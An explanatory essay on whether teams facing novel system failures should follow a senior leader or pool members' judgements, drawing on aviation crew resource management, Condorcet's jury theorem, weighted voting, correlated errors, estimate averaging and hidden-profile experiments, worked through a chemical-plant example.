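# Pooled and authoritative judgement in teams facing novel failures of complex systems

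## Who should decide when a system fails in a new way

Most teams that run airliners, nuclear reactors, operating theatres and large computer networks have one member in charge. When the system fails, the team can do what its most senior member thinks best, or it can combine what several members know. Psychologists, accident investigators and airlines have worked on this choice since the 1970s, and the people who oversee AI systems now face it too. The choice is hardest when nobody on the team has seen the failure before, because nobody can claim to know the answer from experience.

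An *authoritative judgement* is one that a single senior person makes and the others follow. A *pooled judgement* draws on what several people know or estimate, whether they discuss the matter, average their estimates or vote.

Suppose five people are running a chemical plant at night when an alarm warns that the pressure in a storage tank is falling, although every valve on the tank reads closed. The manual doesn't cover this, and none of the five has seen it before. The senior engineer, who has worked at the plant for twenty-five years, suspects a faulty sensor and wants to keep running. One of her colleagues fitted a new relief valve to the tank last week. Another smelled solvent on his round an hour ago, a third knows that the sensor passed a test that morning, and the newest has watched the pressure trend but has no theory. Together, the new valve, the smell and the working sensor point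 to a leak. If the engineer decides alone, she will probably act on the wrong diagnosis. But the building may fill with vapour before all five can agree.

### Four steps, and several ways to pool

The team has to notice that something is wrong, diagnose the cause, choose a response and act on it, and it can organise each of these tasks differently. In the plant, everyone can watch the instruments and suggest causes, while the senior engineer chooses the response. One person at the panel closes the valves, because two people closing valves on different theories would do worse than either alone.

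People may watch less carefully when they think somebody else is watching. This could undermine even noticing, which looks like the easiest step to share because adding observers takes little effort. The social psychologist Robert Helmreich raised this problem in a paper for a 1979 NASA workshop on flight crews, drawing on experiments in which bystanders failed to act, or decided that a situation was harmless, when other people who could act were present. He suspected that crews might likewise grow less vigilant while an air traffic controller was directing them, but this was a prediction from theory.

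The same paper contains a good reason to separate deciding from acting. In a simulator study that Helmreich discussed, several captains took over the controls while also trying to make the main decisions about the flight, and this was associated with serious errors. Attention narrows under stress, so a captain who flies, coordinates the crew and makes decisions all at once will probably do all three worse. Helmreich concluded that crews should avoid overloading the decision-maker above anyone else. A leader can therefore keep the authority to decide and still benefit from handing the controls to someone else.

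Different forms of pooling suit different steps. Averaging requires numerical estimates. If the five engineers estimate that 10, 12, 15, 20 and 43 minutes remain before the leak becomes dangerous, the mean is 20 and the median is 15, because the one high guess raises the mean but not the median. The team can't average the choice between running and shutting down, since running at half load would be a compromise that doesn't fix the leak.

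A vote needs a list of options. It is quick and nobody has to explain their choice, but it gives a newcomer with no theory the same weight as the person who fitted a valve involved in the failure, and five people choosing among three options may not reach a majority. In an open discussion, members exchange facts and reasons, so they can change their minds or reach an answer that none of them had at the start. Discussion takes longer, though, and rank or fluency may determine who is heard.

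*Consultative command* combines pooled and authoritative judgement. Many people help notice and diagnose the problem and suggest options, but one leader decides and may go against the majority. This differs from purely authoritative judgement only if the others' views could change the leader's mind, which they can't if the leader has privately settled the matter before asking.

How much a team gains from any of this depends on who its best member is and whether the team knows it. *Team Leadership and Crew Coordination*, a chapter in a National Academies study of teams that pass suddenly from waiting to heavy work, summarises the research on group problem-solving. A group generally performs between the level of its average member and that of its most competent members. It does better when its persuasive, high-status members are the more competent ones, and worse when they are the less competent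 ones. Most of that research studied strangers doing abstract tasks without stress, so it applies only loosely to a control room. Still, it suggests asking whether the senior engineer is also the person most likely to be right about this particular alarm.

### What seniority is evidence of

A *routine failure* is one the team has a procedure for and has practised. A *novel failure* is one that no procedure covers and no team member has encountered before.

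In a routine failure, seniority is good evidence of skill. The senior person has usually handled or rehearsed the failure more often than anyone else, seen how different responses turned out, and passed checks on this sort of failure before reaching a senior position. *The Challenge of Aviation Emergency and Abnormal Situations* (Burian, Barshi and Dismukes, 2005) includes a report from a pilot who shut down an engine in flight for the first time in twenty years of flying and felt as though he had done it a thousand times, because he had practised it repeatedly in the simulator.

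Nobody has had those repetitions with a novel failure. The encyclopaedia article *United Airlines Flight 232* quotes Al Haynes, who captained a United airliner when it lost all its hydraulic flight controls in 1989, as asking "why would I know more" than the others in the cockpit.

A captain could go through many simulated emergencies and get almost no practice at improvising, at least in the training that Burian and colleagues described in 2005. Instructors gave crews one malfunction after another and often reset the simulator before a crew had finished dealing with a problem. Crews rarely if ever faced a failure that had no checklist, or one where the checklist did not work as expected.

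Burian and colleagues sorted 107 reports of emergencies and abnormal situations into "textbook" cases and all others. Textbook cases usually involved a single malfunction, much simulator practice and a good checklist. The handling went well in 19 of the 22 textbook cases (86%), but in only 6 of the other 85 (7%). These figures need heavy qualification. The reports came from a voluntary American scheme, and Burian and Barshi (2003) explain in *Emergency and Abnormal Situations* that the narratives were unverified and can't be used to estimate how common such events are. A case also counted as badly handled if the fault lay with the checklist or with someone outside the cockpit.

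The larger problem is that "non-textbook" covers much more than "novel". It includes several familiar faults occurring at once, and faults whose checklist is poor or missing. One pilot complained that no checklist covered landing gear that would not retract, a situation that Burian and Barshi class as somewhat common. Another crew lost hydraulic pressure while taxiing, tried a checklist meant only for use in flight, and ran off the end of the taxiway. The figures also compare whole crews, so they cannot show whether captains' performance fell more than first officers' did. The safest reading is that skill at practised failures does not fully carry over to unpractised ones, which makes rank weaker evidence in a novel failure, but not worthless.

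A senior person may still help a good deal, most obviously through general knowledge of the system. An engineer who has never seen a particular alarm may know which tanks share a pipe, and so which explanations are impossible. She may also be calmer. Burian and colleagues note that stress narrows attention and reduces working memory but affects well-learned motor skills much less, so a veteran practised in the routine work may have more attention left for the unfamiliar problem. Her authority to assign work is also useful, even when her own theory is wrong, because she can send one person to look at the valve, put another on the telephone, and stop a third from resetting the alarm.

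Whether a failure is novel also depends on the team. A failure that baffles five people at night may be familiar to the engineer who designed the tank. Phoning that engineer can help the team understand the failure, even if there is still no procedure for it. The senior person often has the standing to make the phone call.

### Novel, severe, urgent or ambiguous

Burian and colleagues treat the level of threat, the time available, complexity and novelty as separate dimensions of a situation, and add that the cues may be ambiguous or contradictory. People tend to use "emergency" for all of these at once, but any of them can occur without the rest. An engine fire is severe but routine, while a strange reading on a machine that nobody needs until Monday is novel but neither severe nor urgent. The crew of Swissair 111 noticed an odd smell and at first could not tell whether it came from a fire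 or the air conditioning. Both were familiar possibilities, so the difficulty was the ambiguity.

The hardest events combine new and familiar problems in ways that are easy to misread. In April 1988 an 18-foot section of fuselage tore away from a Boeing 737 at 24,000 feet, and the crew completed an emergency landing 13 minutes later. By their own estimate, they carried out all or large parts of 17 checklists in that time, mostly from memory. No checklist described the whole event, but the crew already knew how to do much of what it required, and experience was as useful as ever for those parts.

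The distinction matters because each dimension affects a different part of the decision. Time pressure limits how many people a leader can consult, whatever they know. Severity makes a mistake more harmful without changing who is likely to make it. Ambiguity makes a second person more useful for noticing and diagnosing problems. Only novelty directly makes rank a less reliable guide to skill.

Evidence about emergencies in general can mislead for this reason. Helmreich reported that groups under high stress lean more on their leader. He also hypothesised that an authoritarian captain, disliked on ordinary days, might take charge very effectively in an emergency, while a more democratic one might struggle to. If so, it may be because emergencies are urgent and frightening. The hypothesis might then not apply to a slow, novel failure that leaves an hour to think, when the team has time to consult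 and more need to do so.

### How airlines came to the question

In 1977 a KLM Boeing 747 began its take-off at Tenerife, in the Canary Islands, while a Pan Am 747 was still on the runway. The collision killed more than 500 people. According to the trade magazine Pro Pilot, the KLM captain had dismissed two warnings from his flight engineer about the other aircraft. Rank was one factor, but the radio messages were also hard to make out, visibility was getting worse, and a tired crew was under pressure to leave.

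The next year, according to *CRM in the Cockpit* (2025), the crew of United Airlines Flight 173 became so absorbed in a landing-gear problem near Portland, Oregon, that they did not realise they were running out of fuel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, found that the accident happened partly because the captain did not accept input from his juniors and the flight engineer was not assertive enough. Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm cite this finding in *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation* to explain why early training addressed both captains and their juniors.

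The two failings reinforce each other, and safety researchers attribute both to an *authority gradient*, the difference in status between a leader and a subordinate. When the gradient is steep, subordinates withhold or soften warnings, and the leader gets used to not hearing any. Professions differ in how steep they think it should be. Pizzi, Goldfarb and Nash, in *Crew Resource Management and its Applications in Medicine*, describe a survey that asked more than 30,000 airline crew members and 1,033 operating-room staff whether junior members should question senior ones. Among the airline crews, 94% preferred flat hierarchies, while only 55% of attending (fully qualified) surgeons rejected steep ones. The survey measured stated attitudes, and a first officer who supports speaking up on a questionnaire may still stay silent when a warning is needed.

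In 1979 NASA held the workshop for researchers and airlines at which Helmreich spoke. Research presented there traced the human errors in most air crashes to failures of communication, decision-making and leadership. The participants adopted the name "cockpit resource management" for the remedy, which later became "crew resource management" (*CRM*). Also in 1979, the NTSB asked the Federal Aviation Administration to press airlines for "participative management for captains and assertiveness training for other cockpit crewmembers".

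United began developing a programme with a firm of management trainers in 1979. *CRM in the Cockpit* dates its introduction to 1980, while Helmreich and colleagues date it to 1981. Pilots studied their own leadership styles at home and in seminars, then flew simulated flights as a crew and reviewed the videotape together without an examiner present. The airline then erased the tape. Some pilots at the airlines that ran such courses called them "charm school".

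Under CRM, a crew should use every available source of help, including people. Carroll and Taggart, in *Cockpit Resource Management*, their account of the United programme, list five elements: inquiry (asking for information), advocacy (speaking up for a course of action), conflict resolution, critique and decision-making. None of these involves voting on the decision. Carroll and Taggart argue that good teamwork strengthens the captain's command if the captain is open to what the others say, and United called its course Command Leadership Resource Management. *Team Leadership and Crew Coordination* gives a reason for keeping someone in charge. Autocratic captains, whose crews withheld critical information from them, contributed to many accidents, but so did captains who left nobody coordinating the work. CRM is thus a form of consultative command. Accidents are too rare for the accident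 rate to show its effect on safety.

Neither of the accidents that prompted crew resource management training was a novel failure. Running out of fuel is among the most familiar dangers in flying, and at Tenerife the aircraft had nothing wrong with it. In each cockpit the crew had the means to recognise the danger, and the remedy was to get the information to the captain and have him act on it. In a novel failure, there may be no one in the crew who knows the answer. A captain who asks may hear three partial guesses, and whether they are worth more than his own depends on how good each one is and whether they are wrong in the same way.

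## When several judgements beat the best one: the arithmetic

The French mathematician Condorcet worked out in 1785 when a majority vote is more likely to be right than a single voter. His *jury theorem* covers questions with two possible answers, one of them correct. It assumes that every voter has the same probability p of being right, that p is above one half, and that voters err independently, so that one person's mistake gives no clue to whether another is mistaken. Under those conditions, three voters deciding by majority are right more often than one, five are right more often than three, and a very large group is almost always right.

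A coin that comes up heads 60% of the time often lands tails, but over a thousand tosses heads will almost certainly outnumber tails. Even with only five independent voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right more often than a single voter. The chances that exactly three, four or five of them are right are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, so the majority has a 0.683 chance of being right.

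In *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, Shapley and Grofman (1984) also state what the theorem implies when p is below one half. Each added pair of voters then makes the majority less likely to be right, and a very large group is almost always wrong. If p is exactly one half, group size makes no difference.

Members of real teams also differ in skill. Suppose the five people at the chemical plant must decide whether the tank is leaking, and suppose for now that they err independently. In a routine failure, the senior engineer is right 95% of the time and each of her four colleagues 70% of the time. The majority is right if she is right and at least two colleagues agree with her, or if she is wrong and at least three colleagues are right. A majority vote would therefore be right 90% of the time, five percentage points less often than she is, so the team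 should defer to her.

In a novel failure everyone does worse. Suppose the senior engineer is now right 65% of the time and each colleague 60%. The majority is right 70% of the time, so the team should now pool its judgements. These figures are invented, and the result depends on the senior engineer losing most of her lead, which the aviation reports in the previous section suggest but can't prove. With colleagues at 60%, the majority beats her only if her accuracy is below about 73%. An engineer who keeps a larger lead, perhaps because she helped to design the tank, should still make the final decision if the alternative is a vote in which everyone counts equally.

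Medicine offers some evidence that the effect occurs in practice. *Making better decisions in groups*, a research review, describes studies of cancer diagnosis in which the majority verdict of independent doctors was more accurate than the best single doctor's. Those doctors were looking for known diseases, though, so each had a fair chance of being right.

### How much each opinion should count

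In a routine failure, an equal vote wastes some of the senior engineer's skill, but following her alone ignores whatever her colleagues know. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush's *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982) gives the best rule for combining the votes of people of different ability. Each vote should carry a weight proportional to log(p/(1−p)), where p is that person's probability of being right, and the team should choose the side with the larger total.

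The formula comes from multiplying odds. If the two answers start out equally likely, the opinion of the senior engineer, who is right 95% of the time, makes the odds 19 to 1 in favour of her answer. A colleague who is right 70% of the time contributes odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33 to 1. When people err independently, the odds from everyone who gives the same answer multiply, and taking logarithms turns that product into a sum of weights. With natural logarithms, the senior engineer's weight is 2.94 and each colleague's is 0.85.

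In a routine failure, the optimal rule overrules her only if all four colleagues disagree with her, because their combined weight of 3.39 exceeds hers and that of any three doesn't. This would happen in about 2% of such failures, and the colleagues would then be right about 61% of the time. The rule raises the team's accuracy from 0.950 to 0.954, which is hardly worth polling everyone for.

In the novel failure, her weight falls to 0.62 and each colleague's to 0.41. Any three people now outweigh the other two, so a simple majority is the best rule.

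Weak members can be useful even beside much stronger ones. Shapley and Grofman give the example of five independent judges, two of whom are right 90% of the time and three 60% of the time. The probability of a correct decision is 0.900 for one strong judge alone, 0.877 for a simple majority of all five, and 0.927 for a vote with optimal weights. Under those weights, the two strong judges decide whenever they agree, and a majority of the other three decides when they don't. On a real team, this would mean listening most closely to the juniors when the two most experienced people disagree.

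The weights also determine how many people are worth asking. In the novel failure, the senior engineer gains nothing by asking only one colleague, because the colleague's weight of 0.41 can never outweigh her 0.62. Two colleagues together can outvote her, and a majority of the three is right 67% of the time. According to *Are Two Better than One?* (Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, 2017), adding two members to a group helps if their combined weight exceeds that of any existing member, as it does here. In the routine failure, the two colleagues' combined weight is well below the senior engineer's, and adding them to an equal vote would reduce accuracy from 95% to 89%.

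All this assumes that missing a leak is no worse than shutting down a sound plant, which is seldom true. Suppose that in the novel failure the senior engineer and three colleagues say there is no leak, and one colleague says there is. Given the weights, the dissenter has about a 19% chance of being right. If ignoring a real leak would do more than about four times the harm of an unnecessary shutdown, the team should shut down on that one opinion, even though the majority is probably right.

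Estimating p is harder. Training records give some idea of it for a routine failure but not for a novel one, and the team may keep giving the senior engineer's judgement the weight it earned on familiar alarms.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

Independence of errors is a strong assumption, and a secret ballot doesn't guarantee it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* lists several things that link the votes of people who have never spoken to one another, including shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and conditions such as noise or heat. Five people who read the same broken gauge can all make the same mistake. This is a *common-cause error*, a mistake that several people make because they rely on the same faulty source or assumption.

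A *shared mental model*, the common picture that team members hold of what the system is doing, is harder to check than a faulty gauge because everyone uses it to interpret everything else. The operators of the Three Mile Island reactor shared a wrong one in 1979. Suppose the plant team relies on an out-of-date drawing of the pipework, which leaves everyone, including the senior engineer, with only a 40% chance of being right. Even if their errors are otherwise independent, a majority of five is then right only 32% of the time, so the team would do better to follow one person picked at random. It would do better still to take the opposite of the majority's advice, but it could only know this if it knew the drawing was wrong.

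The table gives the probability of a correct diagnosis in each situation. The last column shows the results of applying the optimal rule for routine failures to all three.

| Situation | Senior alone | Majority of five | Senior, unless all four colleagues disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine failure | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Novel failure | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Shared wrong picture | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.36 |

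A team often can't tell which row describes its situation. The rule in the last column is then a reasonable compromise, because its result is never far from the best. It only works if all four colleagues will say openly that they disagree, and a steep authority gradient makes that unlikely.

Voting can be the better choice even when the team might share a wrong picture. In the example, the majority does five points better than the senior engineer when the team's picture is sound and eight points worse when it is wrong. Voting is therefore better on average if the chance of a wrong picture is below about 38%.

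Adding voters doesn't solve the problem either. The Stanford entry describes a version of the jury theorem, due to Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, in which people are competent when the facts before them are helpful and incompetent when the facts mislead. Accuracy still rises with group size, provided that helpful facts are at least as common as equally misleading ones, but it no longer approaches certainty. If the facts mislead in one case out of five and are helpful in the rest, even an enormous group will be right only about 80% of the time. Dietrich (2008) argues that Condorcet's two assumptions, independence and competence, are never justified together. If we treat the shared evidence as fixed, people's remaining errors may well be independent, but we can't assume they are competent, because the evidence may be bad. Averaging over good and bad evidence lets us assume competence,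 but then their errors are correlated.

A small group can sometimes judge better than a large one. According to *The wisdom of (smaller) crowds* (2016), a press release on work by Mirta Galesic and colleagues, groups of about five to seven are likely to beat larger ones at questions such as which diagnosis fits a patient's symptoms. To see how this could happen, suppose that half of a team's problems are easy, so that each person is right 90% of the time, and half are misleading, so that each is right 40% of the time. One person is then right in 65% of cases, a majority of three in 66%, a majority of five in 65% and a very large group in only 50%. Beyond three people, extra votes add almost nothing on the easy problems and make the group considerably less accurate on the misleading ones.

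Deference also makes errors correlated, even when the evidence is good. In one model that the Stanford entry mentions, each voter copies an opinion leader with some fixed probability and otherwise judges alone. If the four colleagues in the novel failure copy the senior engineer half of the time, the majority's accuracy drops from 0.70 to 0.66, which removes nearly all the benefit of asking them. She would still hear five opinions and probably feel more confident because most of them matched her own.

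A leader can avoid some of this by asking for others' views before giving her own. In *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, an article from the Fuqua School of Business, Jack Soll describes an experiment on how people ask for a second opinion. Participants estimated the height of a building, then chose how to ask someone else about it. About 40% chose a question that included their own estimate. Three-quarters of those who wanted to look competent did so, compared with a quarter of those who wanted to avoid influencing the answer. Soll suggests that people say they have an answer in mind but would like to hear the other person's first.

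### Averaging estimates

The team can average its estimates for a question such as how many minutes remain before the leak becomes dangerous. Suppose the true answer is 18 minutes and two people guess 12 and 22. They are wrong by 6 and 4 minutes, but their average, 17, is wrong by only 1, because the guesses fall on either side of the truth and the errors partly cancel. If they guess 22 and 30, both are too high and nothing cancels, so the error of their average, 8 minutes, equals the average of their two errors. Averaging two guesses therefore never has a larger expected error than picking one of them at random, and it has a smaller one whenever the guesses bracket the truth.

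How often errors cancel depends on their correlation, r, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. If n people are equally accurate and every pair of them has the same correlation, their average is as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

people whose errors are independent. The formula follows from the variance of an average, which is 1/n of one person's variance when errors are independent and (1 + (n − 1)r)/n of it when they are correlated. Five judges at r = 0.5 count as 5/3, or about 1.7 independent ones. Fifty judges at the same correlation count as 1.96, and no number of them can count as more than 2. A team in that position would gain more from one person with a different instrument or different training than from dozens of similar colleagues.

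Correlated errors also make it easier for an expert to beat the group. If five equally good judges make independent errors, their average has a typical error 45% as large as one judge's, so a specialist must be more than twice as accurate as each of them to beat it. At r = 0.5 the figure is 77%, and a specialist whose errors are a quarter smaller than each judge's is about as accurate as the average. The formula also overstates the group's accuracy if the judges share a constant bias, because an average of five estimates that are always ten minutes too high is also ten minutes too high.

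Many people don't expect averaging to help at all. In an unpublished draft, *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012) told 96 adults about five committee members whose forecasts of film attendance had average errors of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 people. They then asked how large the error would be if the committee averaged its forecasts. Sixty-seven answered 30, which would be correct only if all five always erred in the same direction.

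Past success is a less reliable guide to future accuracy than it seems, which is a problem for people who distrust averaging and tend to look for the best forecaster instead. Mannes and colleagues give the example of Sung Won Sohn, the most accurate of roughly 50 economists in a *Wall Street Journal* survey for the second half of 2005. His forecasts for the next six months ranked 34th for economic growth and 32nd for inflation.

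In *The wisdom of select crowds*, Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2014) compared three strategies: following the person with the best record, averaging everyone's judgements, and averaging only those of the few people ranked most knowledgeable, which they call a select crowd. Averaging everyone often beat following the person who seemed most knowledgeable. Across simulations and 90 existing data sets, averaging five knowledgeable judges gave very accurate results in a wide range of conditions.

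The 2012 draft covers fewer data sets but shows the size of the differences. In 40 sets of laboratory estimates, the person with the best overall record beat the average participant by 25%, the average of everyone's estimates did so by 37%, and small groups of the people with the best records did so by 42%. The last two figures were statistically indistinguishable. Among professional economists forecasting six American indicators, the most accurate forecaster from the previous period beat the average forecaster by 15%, the whole panel did so by 21%, and small groups of the most accurate recent forecasters did so by 26%.

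Averaging a select crowd, the top few members of a group, hedges against misjudging who is best. Research that Mannes and colleagues review suggests that people can often recognise the better members of a group but not reliably the best one, and are easily misled by confidence or talkativeness. Most of the benefit comes from the first few judgements. When Soll asks his students how many dollars' worth of nickels would fit in a bottle, the typical error falls from $45 for one student to $35 for the average of two and $30 for three.

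These results apply only partly to a novel failure. Economists forecast the same indicators every quarter and soon find out who was right, while nobody at the plant has a track record with this alarm. Soll says that the method is meant for cases where one could ask 30 or more people, and the night shift has five. Still, if the senior engineer can tell roughly who understands the tank, averaging the two or three best-informed estimates is probably safer than relying on one. Mannes and colleagues accept that following the best person is sometimes plainly right, as when a diner's heart stops in a restaurant and the others should look for a doctor instead of pooling their guesses. In that case everyone can tell who the expert is, and the doctor is far more skilled than the other diners.

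### What waiting costs

Asking people takes time, and the tank may get worse in the meantime. Suppose a correct diagnosis always leads to a good outcome if the team acts at once, but only with probability s after a delay. In the novel failure, the senior engineer acting immediately succeeds 65% of the time, and the team acting after a vote succeeds 0.70 × s of the time. The vote is worth the wait only if s is above 0.65/0.70, or about 93%. If each minute of delay lowers s by one percentage point, the team has about seven minutes to vote.

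In the routine failure, almost no delay is worthwhile. The best possible use of the colleagues' opinions raises accuracy from 0.950 to 0.954, so the team should wait for them only if the delay removes less than about half a percent of its chance of success. In the novel failure, if the senior engineer consults two colleagues instead of four, her accuracy rises to 0.67, and the delay must leave at least 97% of the original chance. Consulting fewer colleagues is worthwhile only if it is also much quicker.

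*The Calculus of Committee Composition* works out a similar balance with a fixed cost per judge instead of a deadline. The total cost is the number of judges times the cost of each, plus the cost of a wrong decision times its probability. A panel should keep adding judges until the next one would cost more than the errors that judge would prevent. This rule suits a committee that can set its size in advance. In an emergency, the cost of the next opinion changes as the failure develops, and the team may not know how fast.

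The 93% threshold applies when the team takes no action while it talks. If someone can first do something that is safe under either diagnosis, such as clearing people out of the building, s falls more slowly and the team has time to hear more opinions.

### Whether diversity can beat ability

If similar people make similar mistakes, a team might do better to choose members who think differently, even if they are individually somewhat less skilled. *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity* supports a modest version of this for numerical estimates. It compares groups whose members had all judged intuitively, or all analytically, with groups split evenly between the two, and reports benefits from mixing them.

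Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, made the much bolder claim that a team picked at random from a varied population can outperform a team of its best individual performers. They argued that in a large population the top performers resemble one another, and the loss of variety outweighs their extra ability.

The evidence came from a computer simulation and a theorem. In the simulation, 2,000 positions form a ring, each with a random value, and the aim is to find the highest value. Each "problem solver" is a list of three different step lengths between 1 and 20, such as 12, 4 and 13. From a starting position, the program checks the value 12 places ahead and moves there if it is higher, then tries 4 and 13, and continues until none of the three steps leads to a higher value. Hong and Page ranked all 6,840 possible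 lists by how well they did alone and found that ten lists picked at random, working together, beat the ten best.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, Abigail Thompson (2014), a mathematician at the University of California, Davis, points out that the theorem is false as stated and needs an extra condition. Even the repaired version establishes very little. It assumes that every problem solver working alone sometimes fails, that all of them together always succeed, and that many copies of one solver do no better than a single copy. These assumptions guarantee that a group large enough to contain every kind of solver will beat a group made up of copies of the best one. People on a team are not copies of one another, so the theorem offers no guidance on whom to hire or consult.

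Thompson reproduced the simulation's result but disputed the explanation. Hong and Page had measured diversity by counting the places in which two lists differ. On that measure, one of Thompson's random teams scored 131 and the ten best solvers scored 120, out of a possible 135. If diversity caused the success, teams with the maximum score should do even better. Thompson tried several such teams, and all did worse than the median of 200 random teams. She concluded that the simulation demonstrates the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists already knew.

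Her test is a strong objection to Hong and Page's explanation as they measured it, but their measure is crude. It treats the lists 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 as completely different, although both contain the same three steps. A team could therefore get a perfect score even if its methods overlapped. The underlying idea, that similar experts get stuck in the same places, could still be right.

Later work treats it similarly. *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* attributes the result to the random values in the simulation and argues against calling success on them "ability" or "expertise". The value at one position doesn't help predict the value at the next, so an expert has nothing to understand, whereas pipes and valves obey physical laws that an engineer can learn. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which replicated the models, concludes that diversity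 may sometimes beat ability but that the models can't show when. The case for including people with different knowledge in a novel failure therefore rests on the arithmetic of correlated errors, which is sound, and provides no reason to leave out the most able people.

### Someone has to think of the answer

The jury theorem applies when people choose between two given answers, one of which is right. In a novel failure, somebody must first suggest the right diagnosis, and no weighting of votes can select one that nobody has mentioned. If all five people at the plant are choosing between a faulty sensor and a faulty valve, and the cause is a cracked weld, their vote will be wrong whatever rule they use.

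Groups do much better at suggesting causes than at voting on them, since only one person needs to have the right idea. Suppose the senior engineer has a 40% chance of thinking of the cracked weld and each of four colleagues has a 20% chance. If their ideas are independent, the chance that at least one of the five thinks of it is 75%. Colleagues who would make a vote less accurate can still nearly double the chance that the right answer comes up. The team must then recognise it, though, and a correct suggestion from one junior member looks much like a wrong one until somebody tests it.

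Discussion can also supply a missing answer, as it could with the scattered clues to the leak, and it changes the arithmetic of a vote. When people exchange what they know, each has more evidence, so each person's p may rise. Their errors also become more alike because they reason from the same facts, but the vote may well be more accurate overall. Five people who know all the facts and are each right 80% of the time will vote more accurately than five independent people who are each right 60% of the time, even if the first five all make the same mistakes. This benefit depends on people sharing the facts, and groups in laboratory studies often fail to share what only one member knows.

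## Laboratory teams with a leader: who knows what, and who is heard

The leaking tank at the chemical plant is a *hidden profile*, a problem whose right answer appears only when people combine facts that each of them holds separately. In laboratory experiments, groups with this kind of problem mostly talk about what everybody already knew, so the five people on the night shift may not mention their separate clues when they discuss the leak.

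### Why groups overlook what their members know

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four university students to choose the best of three invented candidates for student body president. They wrote 16 facts about each candidate, using other students' ratings of how desirable and important such facts were. Candidate A had the most good points. When every member read all the facts, 83% of the groups chose him.

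Other groups received the same facts, dealt out unevenly. Everyone read all four of A's bad points, but each member read only two of his eight good points, and no two members read the same ones. For B, everyone read all the good points and each member read a different one of the bad points. Leaving out the neutral facts, the deal looked like this:

| Candidate | All the facts | What each member read |
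|---|---|---|
| A | 8 good, 4 bad | 2 good, 4 bad |
| B | 4 good, 4 bad | 4 good, 1 bad |
| C | 4 good, 4 bad | 1 good, 1 bad |

A group that shared all its information could still have worked out that A was best, and the experimenters had warned members that others might know things they didn't. Before the discussion, 61% of members preferred B and 25% preferred A; afterwards, 75% preferred B and 20% preferred A. Only 5 of the 21 groups chose A.

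Stasser and Titus had expected groups to do better when their members disagreed at the start. To test this, they gave two members of some groups facts that favoured B over C and the other two facts that favoured C over B, while scattering A's good points as before. The disagreement didn't help, and only 2 of the 17 groups that reached a decision chose A.

Part of the explanation is that the more people know a fact, the more likely at least one of them is to remember and mention it. Suppose each member mentions a fact they have read with probability 0.3. A fact that all four have read then comes up 76% of the time, compared with 30% for a fact that only one has read. With the facts distributed as in the table, the group would hear on average about 2.4 of A's good points and 3 of his bad ones, and 3 of B's good points and 1.2 of his bad ones. B would look better than A even if nobody were biased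 and everyone listened carefully.

Stasser and Titus argue that preferences make this worse because people more easily remember facts that support their favourite and feel that others expect them to argue for it. Participants wrote down what they could remember about the candidates before and after the discussion. In the groups with scattered facts, members remembered more of the winner's good points afterwards, which most of them had read at the start. Their memory of his bad points, which they could have learned from one another, did not improve comparably. Memory is only indirect evidence of what people said, but the decisions also support the argument. In 47 groups, one candidate began with more supporters than any other, and 43 of those groups chose that candidate. All seven groups that chose A despite the scattered facts had at least two members who preferred him from the beginning.

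Discussion worked much like a vote, with the same strengths and weaknesses. When everyone had all the facts, 67% of individuals preferred A before discussion and 83% of groups chose him. When the facts were divided among the members, 23% of individuals preferred him beforehand and 18% of groups chose him.

Later experiments have repeated the main finding many times. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*, a 2012 meta-analysis (a study that statistically combines earlier results) by Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod, covers 65 studies and more than 3,000 groups. Groups facing a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the solution than groups whose members all had full information. Groups also mentioned far more of the facts their members shared than of the facts only one member held, by an average of two standard deviations. Groups that brought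 out more of the unshared facts made better decisions.

These findings don't show that the senior person should decide alone. The meta-analysis compares groups whose members each have only some of the facts with groups whose members all have the full set, and a leader who has only some of the facts is no better informed than anyone else. In the 1985 experiment, a member picked at random before the discussion would have chosen A 23% of the time, hardly better than the groups' 18%. The groups failed to use the members' combined knowledge, which a leader deciding alone would not have had.

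The experiments also give little evidence of how often real teams meet a hidden profile. Stasser and Titus give the example of three people who between them hold seven facts in favour of one option and four in favour of another. If each person knows a fair sample of the eleven, all three prefer the better option before anyone speaks, and they can act on their first impressions. The group needs a thorough discussion only if the facts that everyone knows favour the worse option. Nobody has measured how often novel failures produce that situation, but they could well do so, because everyone can see the alarm and the valve indicators while only individuals know the unusual observations.

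### Getting the unshared facts out

Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, gave three-person groups a choice between two professors, one of whom had been nominated for a teaching award. All three members received the same half of the information, and the experimenters divided the rest among them. The groups talked more about the information they shared, but the quality of their decisions depended only on how much unshared information they discussed. If this holds in a control room, going back over an alarm display that everyone has already seen will not improve the diagnosis. A leader who asks each person "what have you seen that the rest of us haven't?" will probably learn more than one who asks "what do you think it is?", because the second question can lead people to state a preference and then defend it.

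Teams seem to do better when their members know one another. Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, in *Group composition and decision making*, had groups identify a suspect from a set of clues. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had the same clues, but when individuals held critical clues that nobody else had, groups did best if all their members, or two out of three, already knew each other. Strangers tended to add up the views they already held, while familiar groups pooled their information. Many hidden-profile experiments use students with little history as a team, so these experiments may exaggerate the problem for a night shift that has worked together for years. They may be a better guide to an airline crew whose members met that morning.

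Another remedy is devil's advocacy, in which someone argues against the emerging decision. In an experiment described in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups that used this technique made better decisions than groups that discussed freely. They also had more personal conflict, which could make their decisions harder to carry out. The paper adds that the benefit may be smaller when the right answer is more deeply hidden, so the technique might be weakest where a team needs it most. It might also fail to persuade people who have heard all the facts, because people tend to give more weight to new information that fits what they already believe.

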